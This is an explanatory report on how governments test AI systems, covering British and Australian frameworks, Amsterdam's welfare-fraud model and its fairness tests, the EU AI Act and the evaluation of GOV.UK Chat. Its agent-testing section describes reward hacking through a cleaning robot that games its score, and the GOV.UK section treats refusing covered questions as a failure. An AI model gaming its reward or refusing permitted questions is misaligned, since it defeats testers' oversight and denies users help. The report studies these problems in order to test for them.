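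During data preparation, the team might find that 2% of records have no age or that men outnumber women 70 to 30. It can compare these figures with a limit such as "no group below 15% of the data". It also counts the examples of each situation the system will meet, and may add synthetic data for situations that are rare but critical. Some of the checks remain after training as validators that screen the live system's inputs.

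During model development, testers compare the model's scores with the targets, such as 92% accuracy on held-back data against a target of 90%. A score of 99% on the training data and 85% on the held-back data would suggest overfitting. Subject experts also look at which inputs drive the predictions, since a model can score well by relying on something irrelevant.

The validation and verification phase also covers the system around the model. In the framework's sample scorecard, the system meets its accuracy target, answers in 800 milliseconds on average against a one-second limit, and runs for 24 hours without crashing, but it has two security holes. One of them would let an attacker inject commands into the database. The test report recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or reworking the system. If an ethical or safety problem can't be fixed, the governance board has to accept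 it explicitly, which amounts to accepting a residual risk.

Deployment starts with a smoke test, a quick run through the main workflow. For example, a user submits an application, the AI scores its risk, the database updates and the user gets a notification. The sample figures for live speed are an average of 850 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 1.3 seconds, meaning one request in twenty takes longer than that. This system would meet a one-second limit on the average but not on the 95th percentile, so the planning document has to state which figure the limit applies to.

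Once the system is live, the team measures drift as the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data, and gets an alert when it exceeds a set threshold. The team reruns the test suite after updates, and any retrained model needs new tests and a new sign-off. When the system is retired, someone checks that the team has archived or deleted personal data as policy requires.

### Can staff stop the system and reverse its decisions?

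Government testers already check backups, alerts, permissions and audit logs before new software goes live. For AI, the framework adds mechanisms for overriding decisions, shutting the system down and undoing decisions, each with its own measure. The override rate is the percentage of AI decisions that human operators override. Mean time to shutdown is the average time from starting a shutdown until the AI is fully off. The "undo request rate" is the percentage of decisions that are later reversed.

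Suppose a tool decides 600 applications an hour. If caseworkers change 24 of those decisions, the override rate is 4%, and if nine of the 600 are later reversed, the undo rate is 1.5%. If shutdown takes 15 minutes, the tool makes another 150 decisions after someone notices a fault and begins the shutdown. A tool that is slow to shut down therefore needs a better undo mechanism.

The community reads a high override or undo rate as a sign of poor decisions or lack of trust. Low rates are harder to interpret. A 1% override rate could mean that the model is excellent, or that caseworkers have two minutes per case and approve everything. A team could distinguish the two in a rehearsal by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the caseworkers catch. The undo rate also leaves out people who never learn that they can challenge a decision. Its name is somewhat confusing, because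 it counts only reversals, not requests that staff refuse.

Teams need real decisions to measure override and undo rates, so before launch they can do this only in a pilot or a rehearsal. At this stage, the framework therefore calls for working mechanisms and the ability to measure them, but sets no targets. Shutdown time is easier to test in advance, but the mean can hide the slow drill that most needs investigation. For example, drills of 2, 3 and 40 minutes have a mean of 15 minutes.

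Stopping the AI also requires people who can do the work without it. The community warns that automation can erode the skills of staff who check outputs or take over during an outage. A successful manual drill at launch is weak evidence that the same office could still do the work manually three years later, so the drills need repeating.

### Attributes, modules and kinds of system

The framework defines 21 quality attributes, from fairness and safety to portability, and maps them in two matrices. The first shows the phases in which a team should consider each attribute. Transparency is ticked for five of the seven phases. Functional suitability, meaning whether the system does its job, is ticked for only one, even though the sample outputs for both model development and validation include accuracy figures. A team that followed the matrix without reading the phase descriptions would test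 accuracy too rarely.

The second matrix assigns each attribute to one or two of nine test modules:

- data and input validation
- functionality
- bias and fairness
- explainability and transparency
- robustness and adversarial testing
- performance and efficiency
- system and integration testing
- user acceptance and ethical review
- continuous monitoring and improvement

The content of a module depends on the kind of AI. The functionality module has the clearest examples.

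For a rule-based system, testers check every rule, combinations of rules and the values at each limit. In the framework's example, a person is eligible if their income is below £20,000 and their savings are below £5,000. An applicant with an income of exactly £20,000 should be refused. If a programmer writes "at most" instead of "below", tests at £19,000 and £21,000 will still pass, and only the test at exactly £20,000 will expose the mistake. However, if the law allows £20,000, the specification and the expected result are both wrong, and the system would pass verification while refusing people who qualify.

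Testers of a machine-learning model measure its error rates on new data and add metamorphic tests. In the framework's example of a metamorphic test, a 5% change in the brightness of a medical image should not radically change the prediction. A usable test case has to define "radically". If the cut-off for a positive result is 0.60, a test that compares only the final results would fail a model whose score drops from 0.61 to 0.59 but pass one whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.65.

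Testing generative AI requires human graders as well as automatic scores. A model asked to summarise an article in one sentence should give a short, factual and safe answer. BLEU and ROUGE, two common automatic scores, measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, so a summary that drops "not" can score well on both even if it reverses the meaning.

For agents, the community adds tests for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for a clean floor and exploits the scoring by staying near its charging dock. This could happen if the reward depended on the floor that the robot's own sensor sees, because a spot where nobody walks stays clean. Testers could not then use the robot's score as a test oracle. They would need a separate measurement, such as the dirt left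 across the whole room, repeated in rooms with different layouts.

Under the framework, these results should give near-certainty about each rule in a rule-based system, but only statistical confidence about models and agents. The near-certainty doesn't extend to combinations of rules, since just 20 yes-or-no conditions can be combined in more than a million ways.

### The Australian standard

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency released its *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) at the end of July 2025 (Pollock, 2025, *Govt use of AI now guided by technical standard*). The standard contains 42 statements covering a system's life from design to decommissioning, each with criteria that agencies "must" or "should" meet. Statements 26 to 30 cover evaluation and contain 19 criteria, of which 15 are required.

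These five statements apply only to formal testing, which *Evaluate* defines as testing a formally versioned system to decide whether to put it into production. Any testing a team does on an earlier prototype is informal. An agency that buys a system may have to install it in its own environment before formal testing can begin.

Separating formal from informal testing is useful only if the informal work doesn't bias the formal result. If developers adjust a system until it passes 200 test questions, a formal test on the same 200 shows very little. *Statement 26* therefore requires separate data for formal testing, test subjects who did not help to develop the system, and some independence between testers and developers.

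The Digital Transformation Agency's Statement 27 requires tests of whether people can control the system, whether its audience understands the outputs, and whether logs record who changed what and when. Statement 28 adds tests with heavy loads, harmful inputs and deliberately introduced faults. Statement 29 covers legal compliance and known security weaknesses, and Statement 30 requires trials with varied users in their own working conditions. The control test has no metric, so an agency could use the British measures of overriding and shutdown.

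The agency recommends red teaming and regression testing but does not require them. Making regression testing optional is odd, given that the agency itself calls for more thorough regression testing of AI. A later statement partly compensates by requiring periodic tests after deployment.

In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agents. The addendum breaks an agent's work into parts, whereas the British example concentrates on the agent's goal and reward. Agencies must measure how often each agent completes its task, and check whether it picks the right tool, passes the tool accurate values, stays within its limits and retrieves the right information from memory. Checking these steps separately makes failures easier to locate, since an agent can choose the right database and still search for the wrong person.

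### Pass rules for outputs that vary

Statement 26 requires agencies to define how they will decide whether a test case has passed. For systems whose outputs vary, it suggests repeating the test case and setting a threshold, a minimum or an average. It gives no figures but cites a European rule on driver-drowsiness warnings as an example of the statistical approach.

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), manufacturers test drowsiness warnings on at least ten people, who drive on a road or in a simulator and rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. The manufacturer calculates sensitivity for each driver and averages the results. The system passes if the average is above 40%, or above 35% on an open road. It also passes if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%, with a similar small reduction for open roads.

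A system that warned half the drivers nine times out of ten and never warned the other half would average 45% and pass the criterion based on the average. The Commission prefers the criterion based on the interval because it favours systems that work for all drivers, but manufacturers need to meet only one of the two. Neither criterion limits false alarms, although the regulation separately requires manufacturers to minimise errors.

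Running one prompt on a language model repeatedly does not add independent trials the way adding drivers does. Repeated runs can still expose an occasional error, though it may take many. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 5% of the time, five runs have a 23% chance of revealing the error, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%. An agency with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more questions and more runs of each question.

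Experimental evidence supports doing some of both. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. Over five runs with identical settings and a temperature of zero, 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once. Yorke also compared eight reasonable setups with different prompts and output formats. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions were assigned different topics depending on the setup. Under an acceptance criterion based on overall accuracy, the eight setups would look nearly interchangeable.

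As in back-to-back testing, the versions can also agree on a wrong answer. For 191 questions, all eight versions agreed on a label that differed from the human coders', though some of those human labels may be debatable.

When nobody can specify the right output, statement 26 suggests comparing the system with a baseline, which can be an older version, a simpler program or staff doing the work by hand. This tests whether the AI improves on what the agency already has, but small improvements are hard to demonstrate. Suppose staff misfile 8% of 1,000 letters and a new classifier misfiles 7% of another 1,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the classifier doing 3.3 percentage points better to 1.3 points worse. Testing both on the same letters would usually narrow the interval. A baseline can also be too easy to beat, so the agency still needs a limit on how many misfiled letters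 it will accept.

### How much testing does a risk need?

Neither framework specifies how many cases to test. The British framework makes rigour proportional to risk and contrasts a typo corrector with a system that diagnoses illness. High-risk systems need exhaustive testing, possibly with mathematical proofs or outside audits, while low-risk tools can have lighter checks. Two teams could agree that a system is high-risk, yet one might test it on 100 cases and the other on 10,000.

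Yorke, who analysed 37 British and EU documents, notes that the framework gives one illustrative threshold, which is that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That threshold means little without a sample size. If reviewers accept 41 of 50 outputs, the rate is 82%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 69% to 90%. Yorke also found that the British guidance recommends repeating prompts but sets no common statistic for how well the answers should agree.

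Australia's required criteria do not become stricter as risk rises. The second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect in December 2025 and binds most central government bodies. According to ACS (2025), a professional body for technology workers, the policy requires high-risk uses to be overseen by a board or senior executive and reviewed every year. These rules determine who approves the system and how often, but not how many cases to test.

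No single error limit would suit every system, but either government could prescribe a calculation, such as the rule of three, and let each team set its own limit.

### Linking each risk to a test

The British matrices have rows for attributes such as fairness, but not for the individual risks in a team's register. Suppose a register lists two fairness risks, that a tool performs worse for older applicants and that it performs worse for people with limited English. A team could test the tool by age and complete the bias and fairness module without testing the language risk.

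The Australian standard comes closer because it recommends tracing test cases to requirements, design and risks to find gaps, which would reveal the missing language test. But tracing is one of the four criteria in statements 26 to 30 that agencies can skip and still meet the standard. The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agents links general risks to specific criteria. For example, it pairs the risk that agents' failures go undetected and spread into live use with the four evaluation criteria for agents. These links help an agency start a risk register, but the agency still has to connect its own risks to test cases, as ISO/IEC's risk-based method requires.

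### Evidence of use

Little published evidence shows that either framework improves testing. CDDO mentions GOV.UK Chat and a procurement recommendation tool as examples of government AI, but does not report that either team used the framework. The reviewers' experience makes the advice more credible, but does not show that following it improves testing. Yorke's analysis covers what the documents require and does not examine what public bodies do in practice.

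In Australia, ACS describes the government's policy as "strongly" recommending the technical standard, so the standard's "must" requirements bind only agencies that adopt it. The Digital Transformation Agency assessed how the standard applied to a selection of real uses across government, from early trials to systems in operation. It found that the evaluation statements apply fully to systems that agencies build or manage themselves. They apply conditionally to largely external products such as Copilot, because the agency using the product may need the supplier's agreement or extra testing. The Digital Transformation Agency did not report any faults found by the tests, or any comparison with projects that did not use the standard.

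## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: one risk tested in three phases

Amsterdam's tests of Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, found faults, and outsiders have examined the results. The city began designing the model in 2019. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents and received them immediately. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their own tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists had to rely on the officials to return the true totals, though they saw no sign that the officials hadn't.

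### The system and the staff around it

When a resident of Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

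Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators, find problems in a larger share of those it sent, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do all this better than caseworkers. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature. It adds up the points an applicant gets from the curves and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Staff could therefore see how much the number of addresses had raised someone's score, but they could not tell from the curves whether migrants tend to have more addresses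 on file, which would make that feature a proxy too.

Applications that scored above 0.56 got a flag. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee then checked whether the flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and someone from the income department decided on the benefit. Applications without a flag went to the income department, whose staff could still refer them for investigation. No one could be denied a benefit because of a flag alone, so the fairness tests dealt with the harm of investigating people who had done nothing to warrant it.

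### Impact assessments in place of a risk register

The city recorded the project's risks in several impact assessments, covering data protection, human rights, the use of AI and information security. According to the Algorithm Register, the assessments showed how far the city could remove or reduce each risk and what risk would remain. One risk was that staff would trust the model too much, so the city gave them work instructions and training. It built a set of bias tests to address the risk of discrimination.

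The city also took its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens without democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

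The team responded by removing age and some other features, then continued the project. This addressed a possible cause of bias, but no test could resolve the objection that the city should not score welfare applicants at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made a similar objection. He also raised a concern that tests could address, warning that a model that treats migrants fairly on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas.

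### Four measures of fairness

A fairness test needs a measure, and the same confusion matrix can yield several. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants whom it flags wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
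| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants not worth investigating whom it flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on statistical parity (equal flag rates) and on both false positive measures, but it treats Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch person is more likely to be a mistake.

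The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that the same proportion of each group would face needless investigation. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because testers need to know only how many applicants there were and which flags were wrong. For the false positive rate, they must also know which unflagged applications deserved investigation, but most unflagged applications are not investigated.

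### Tests on historical data

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using their outcomes as labels. Investigators' judgement therefore served as the test oracle, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned this bias, and a test against the same labels would have scored its biased predictions as correct.

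The mix of training cases also differed from what the model would screen in use. Investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This changes what a score means. Suppose the training cases were split evenly, 7% of live applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would mean a 56% chance that a case deserved investigation in the training data, but only about a 9% chance in live use. To keep the chance at 56%, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.94.

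### The pre-pilot and the reweighted model

In the next phase, called the "pre-pilot", the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right. Their findings did not affect the applicants, so the city could test the model on a realistic mix of applications without exposing anyone to a needless investigation.

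The test found that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also measured wrongful flags by its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing a manual process, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

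The team then retrained the model on reweighted data. Among cases labelled "worth investigating", the team gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. In a standard version of this technique, if 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases carry that label, the 40 Western cases get a weight of 1.25 each and the 60 non-Western cases 0.83. Each group then counts as having 50 such cases, so features that merely stand in for nationality become less useful for predicting the label.

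The reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. It was not meant to correct other biases, and the difference between men and women remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tested for. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

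These results were weaker evidence than the first pre-pilot results, because the team had already used the same data to find the bias it was correcting. The reweighted model would also have flagged some applications that the first model had not, and the experts had re-examined only those the first model flagged. Testing the correction on new applications, still without consequences for anyone, would have been better. The team's records were also incomplete. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain.

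### The live pilot

The city then ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Sources differ on the dates of this pilot. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August.

The bias returned in the opposite direction:

| Who was more likely to get a wrongful flag? | Caseworkers | First model, pre-pilot | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, live pilot |
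| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By gender | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot was also ineffective. Investigations increased, but each was about as likely to find something as when caseworkers chose the cases. The journalists suspect that the 0.56 cut-off was too low for live applications, which fits the difference in the mix of cases. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer applications, but not necessarily removed the bias.

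The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021. The labels may also be a cause, because enforcement staff decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong, and the bias measured from their decisions ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own. If those staff confirmed flags against non-Dutch applicants more readily, more of the recorded mistakes would involve Dutch applicants even if the model treated both groups alike. The city could have tested this by having two people judge each flagged application without knowing the applicant's nationality.

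In late November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost the city about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating.

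According to openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman stopped the model's use because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No sample of applications could have provided that certainty. A good model could meet a criterion that set a maximum gap and a confidence level, for example that the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference in false positive share must be below three percentage points. Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Still, if the model had increased the number of investigations, as Lighthouse Reports found, it had failed at its main purpose, which was reason enough to stop using it on live applications.

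### Is a trade-off between the measures guaranteed?

Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false discovery rates. It says that reducing bias by one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another whenever the true share of applications worth investigating differs between groups.

The published rates are enough to check this. For each group, let b be the base rate, meaning the share of applicants worth investigating. Let s be the flag rate, d the false discovery rate, q the false positive share and f the false positive rate. From the definitions,

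q = d × s

q = (1 − b) × f

The second equation gives the base rate, b. For Dutch applicants, 1 − b is 13.70/25.86, or 0.530, so b is about 47.0%. For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − b is 17.68/43.88, or 0.403, so b is about 59.7%. Such high rates suggest that the figures come from the historical data, although the false positive shares differ by 29%, close to the 30% gap in the pre-pilot. Whichever source is right, the base rates depend on investigators' labels, so they do not show that non-Dutch applicants made more errors.

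The base rate does not appear in the first equation. If two groups have the same flag rate and the same false discovery rate, they automatically have the same false positive share, however much their base rates differ. The conflict comes from the second equation. With different base rates, equal false positive shares require unequal false positive rates, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. These invented results, with the Dutch figure first in each cell, use the base rates of 47.0% and 59.7%:

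| What is equal | Flag rate | False discovery rate | False positive share | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything except the false positive rate | 40% / 40% | 35% / 35% | 14% / 14% | 26.4% / 34.7% |
| False positive rate and flag rate | 40% / 40% | 39.7% / 30.2% | 15.9% / 12.1% | 30% / 30% |
| False positive rate and false discovery rate | 45.4% / 34.5% | 35% / 35% | 15.9% / 12.1% | 30% / 30% |

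Lighthouse Reports is therefore partly right about exact equality, because a model with equal false positive rates cannot also have equal flag rates and equal false discovery rates. But a model with equal false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose, can also have equal flag rates and equal false discovery rates.

A smaller gap on one measure does not always mean a larger gap on another. Suppose the city had taken the first model and cancelled 22.5% of its flags against non-Dutch applicants at random. Their false positive share would fall to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants. The gap in flag rates would shrink from 18.5 to 6.5 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates from 18.0 to 8.1. The false discovery rate would stay the same, because random cancellation removes right and wrong flags in equal proportion. This would narrow three gaps without widening the fourth,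 but no city should do it, because it treats people differently by nationality and misses more real problems.

The trade-off that Lighthouse Reports observed therefore resulted from this particular correction. A likely explanation is that reweighting lowered the scores of non-Western applicants, so the model flagged only the strongest cases among them, while more doubtful cases among Western applicants crossed the cut-off. Flags against Western applicants were probably already wrong more often, and this change would have made them even less reliable.

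A model can also give equal results across groups and still be useless. If non-Dutch applicants had the same flag rate, false discovery rate and false positive share as Dutch applicants, then at a base rate of 59.7% the model would flag 35.0% of the non-Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and 34.0% of those who did not, which is hardly better than random selection. A fairness criterion therefore needs to be combined with a minimum sensitivity for each group.

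The conflict between the two false positive measures also depends on the unusual mix of cases in the data. If the base rates in live use were 5% and 8%, equal false positive shares would mean false positive rates that differed by only about 3%, such as 10.0% and 10.3%. The false discovery rate would still be a problem because, as with the hospital's X-ray program, an equally accurate model's flags are less reliable where the base rate is lower.

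### What the pilot could not show

The pilot could not show whether Smart Check was better than caseworkers screening the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process, so the city had nothing to compare it with. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time. Both accounts may refer to the check by enforcement staff in the Algorithm Register's procedure. That check came after the model's verdict, so it would not show what a caseworker would have decided without the model.

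The lack of a comparison also makes it hard to settle a disagreement about the outcome. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports describes little improvement and clear bias. Any comparison with caseworkers has to use their results from an earlier period, when the applications may have been different.

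Sample size could account for part of the disagreement about bias. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the relative difference would be 22%. But the 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.3 to +6.9 percentage points, so the city could not rule out chance. The same 22% would be stronger evidence if the overall rate of wrongful flags were higher. Comparisons within smaller groups, such as the migrant women de Zwart was concerned about, would be much less certain.

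The pilot was also poorly suited to counting missed cases, because an unflagged application that deserved investigation would be recorded only if someone in the income department noticed it and referred it.

The city could have improved the design by assigning applications at random to the model or to a caseworker, and having the same investigators judge the flags from both without knowing their source. It could also have had caseworkers examine a random sample of unflagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to estimate how many the model should have flagged.

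### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, after the pilot had ended. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. A model like Smart Check would very probably count as high-risk.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify risks, treat them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. A city that builds its own system is the provider. Before putting the system into service, the provider must test it against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Amsterdam had chosen its metric in advance, but a demand for certainty about discrimination would be hard to describe as a probabilistic threshold.

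According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The pre-pilot, which reran old applications without consequences, is probably exempt, but the live pilot would not be. Under Article 60, the provider must submit a plan for a real-world test to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval, though 30 days without a reply can count as approval. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, and the people affected must normally give informed consent and be free to withdraw.

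In its pilot, Amsterdam ran all incoming applications through the model. If the city had required applicants' consent, caseworkers would have had to screen the applications of anyone who refused. Those applicants would not have made a reliable comparison group, because people who refuse may differ from people who agree.

These duties have different starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including Article 9, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 60 is in a different chapter and seems to have applied since August 2026. Its force before December 2027 is unclear, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed.

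The amending law also broadens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. That basis now covers organisations that use a high-risk system as well as those that build one. They may use sensitive data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

The Act does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Technical standards may eventually give more guidance, but as of an October 2026 update, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports only one published standard, on quality management. Until more appear, a city in Amsterdam's position would have to choose its own measure and limit.

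## Two British government language-model tools, from pilot to live use

Amsterdam could count its model's mistakes because each flag was either right or wrong. A language model writes text, which can be partly right, or correct but missing something important, so testers first have to decide what counts as an error. Two British government bodies faced this problem with tools that went live about a month apart in spring 2026. GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions about government services. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises interviews with asylum seekers for the officials who decide their claims.

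### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. According to its paper *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the system uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the guidance on GOV.UK, and a language model then writes an answer from the passages the search finds.

One layer of safeguards blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything. A router sorts messages into types such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer. For the last type, the system searches by meaning instead of exact wording, ranks current and authoritative pages higher, and passes the best passages to an Anthropic model. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer. A second layer of safeguards then checks the response.

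Each step can fail separately. The router might treat a real question as a request for advice, or the search might return an old page that the model then summarises faithfully. The team therefore tests the components one by one as well as the whole system, using six criteria. The examples of failure here are invented:

| Criterion | What the answer should do | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
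| Groundedness | Follow the retrieved guidance strictly | Adds a deadline that none of the retrieved pages mention |
| Relevance and answer rate | Address the question, and handle out-of-scope questions correctly | Refuses a question that the guidance covers |
| Factual accuracy | Match GOV.UK on every fact | Gives last year's tax rate |
| Factual completeness | Include all necessary details | Explains a benefit but omits the savings limit |
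| Reliability | Stay consistent | Answers the same question differently the next day |
| Reputational safety | Avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content | Insults a claimant |

The team wanted every change to improve at least one criterion without harming the others. This is a sensible regression rule, but small losses are hard to see in noisy scores. If ten successive changes each lowered completeness by 0.3 percentage points, each loss could go unnoticed while the total reached three points. Comparing each new version with a much older one, as well as with its predecessor, would help catch the cumulative loss.

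### Five years of caution in three

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks. The first three were internal and included red teaming by colleagues from across government. The service then tested the system with a dozen users and, in the final phase, invited 1,000 more. Experts found that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases the system presented false information as fact, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate.

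The experiment also showed that some users dismissed the possibility of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name, a risk that testing the model alone could not have revealed. A wrong answer could therefore do more harm on GOV.UK than on a less trusted website. The current app asks new users to double-check answers and links answers to the guidance behind them.

Two public pilots followed. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions during a four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app. The app pilot was smaller because it concentrated on parts of the system that had changed. For example, the system could not confidently answer some questions in the web pilot because of how people phrased them, so the team enabled it to ask for clarification. It now answers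 88% of questions within its scope.

In the web pilot, the team set 99 people timed tasks, asked 15 to keep diaries for a week, and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand. For the app, it had 144 people compare answers delivered at different speeds. Satisfaction rose when answers came faster than the actual average of 10.7 seconds.

In a survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful. That figure seems to come from 45 responses, which would give a 95% Wilson interval of 59% to 84%. More responses would narrow the interval, but the survey still wouldn't measure accuracy, since a person who believes a wrong answer may find it useful.

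### What the 90% accuracy figure counts

Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers answered only part of the question.

This strict rule makes it harder to score well with vague answers. But it also puts very different failures in the same 10%, so omitting a helpline number counts the same as telling an eligible parent not to apply for childcare support. A separate limit on answers that could make someone lose money or a legal right would give the agency more information about harm than a single accuracy score.

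Research on other chatbots shows what such errors can look like. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that works on data policy, compared general-purpose models' answers to more than 22,000 synthetic questions with information on GOV.UK. The models were generally accurate but occasionally very wrong. The errors included one model's claim that a pregnant woman could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it isn't available, and another's claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order. These results don't measure the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, which answers only from retrieved guidance. But the questions are public, so the agency could run its own system on them and publish the serious errors separately.

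Accuracy also depends on which questions the system answers. If it answers 88 of every 100 in-scope questions and 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 of the 100 questions get an accurate answer. Refusing the hardest questions could raise the accuracy score while helping fewer people, so a pass rule needs to include both the answer rate and accuracy. The Government Digital Service reports both but does not state the minimum it required for either before launch.

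The 14-point rise is not a controlled comparison because the models, the search and the subject matter all changed during development. When the web pilot began in November 2024, the tool's welcome message offered help with business and trade, whereas the 90% figure covers all topics. The team would need to run the old and new versions on the same questions to measure how much the system itself had improved.

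Sampling error is probably a minor concern, and errors in the scoring could matter more. In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 90% figure comes from that review, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 88% to 92%, or somewhat wider because some people asked several questions.

### When a language model does the marking

Automated grading makes it practical to repeat a large test after every change. In this method, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", a language model typically receives a question, an answer, scoring instructions and sometimes a reference answer or source text, and returns a verdict. The model serves as the test oracle, so if it makes mistakes, the measured accuracy will be wrong however large the sample is.

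Let t be the true share of accurate answers, a the share of accurate answers that the judge accepts, and c the share of inaccurate answers that it wrongly accepts. The measured accuracy is then

m = a × t + c × (1 − t)

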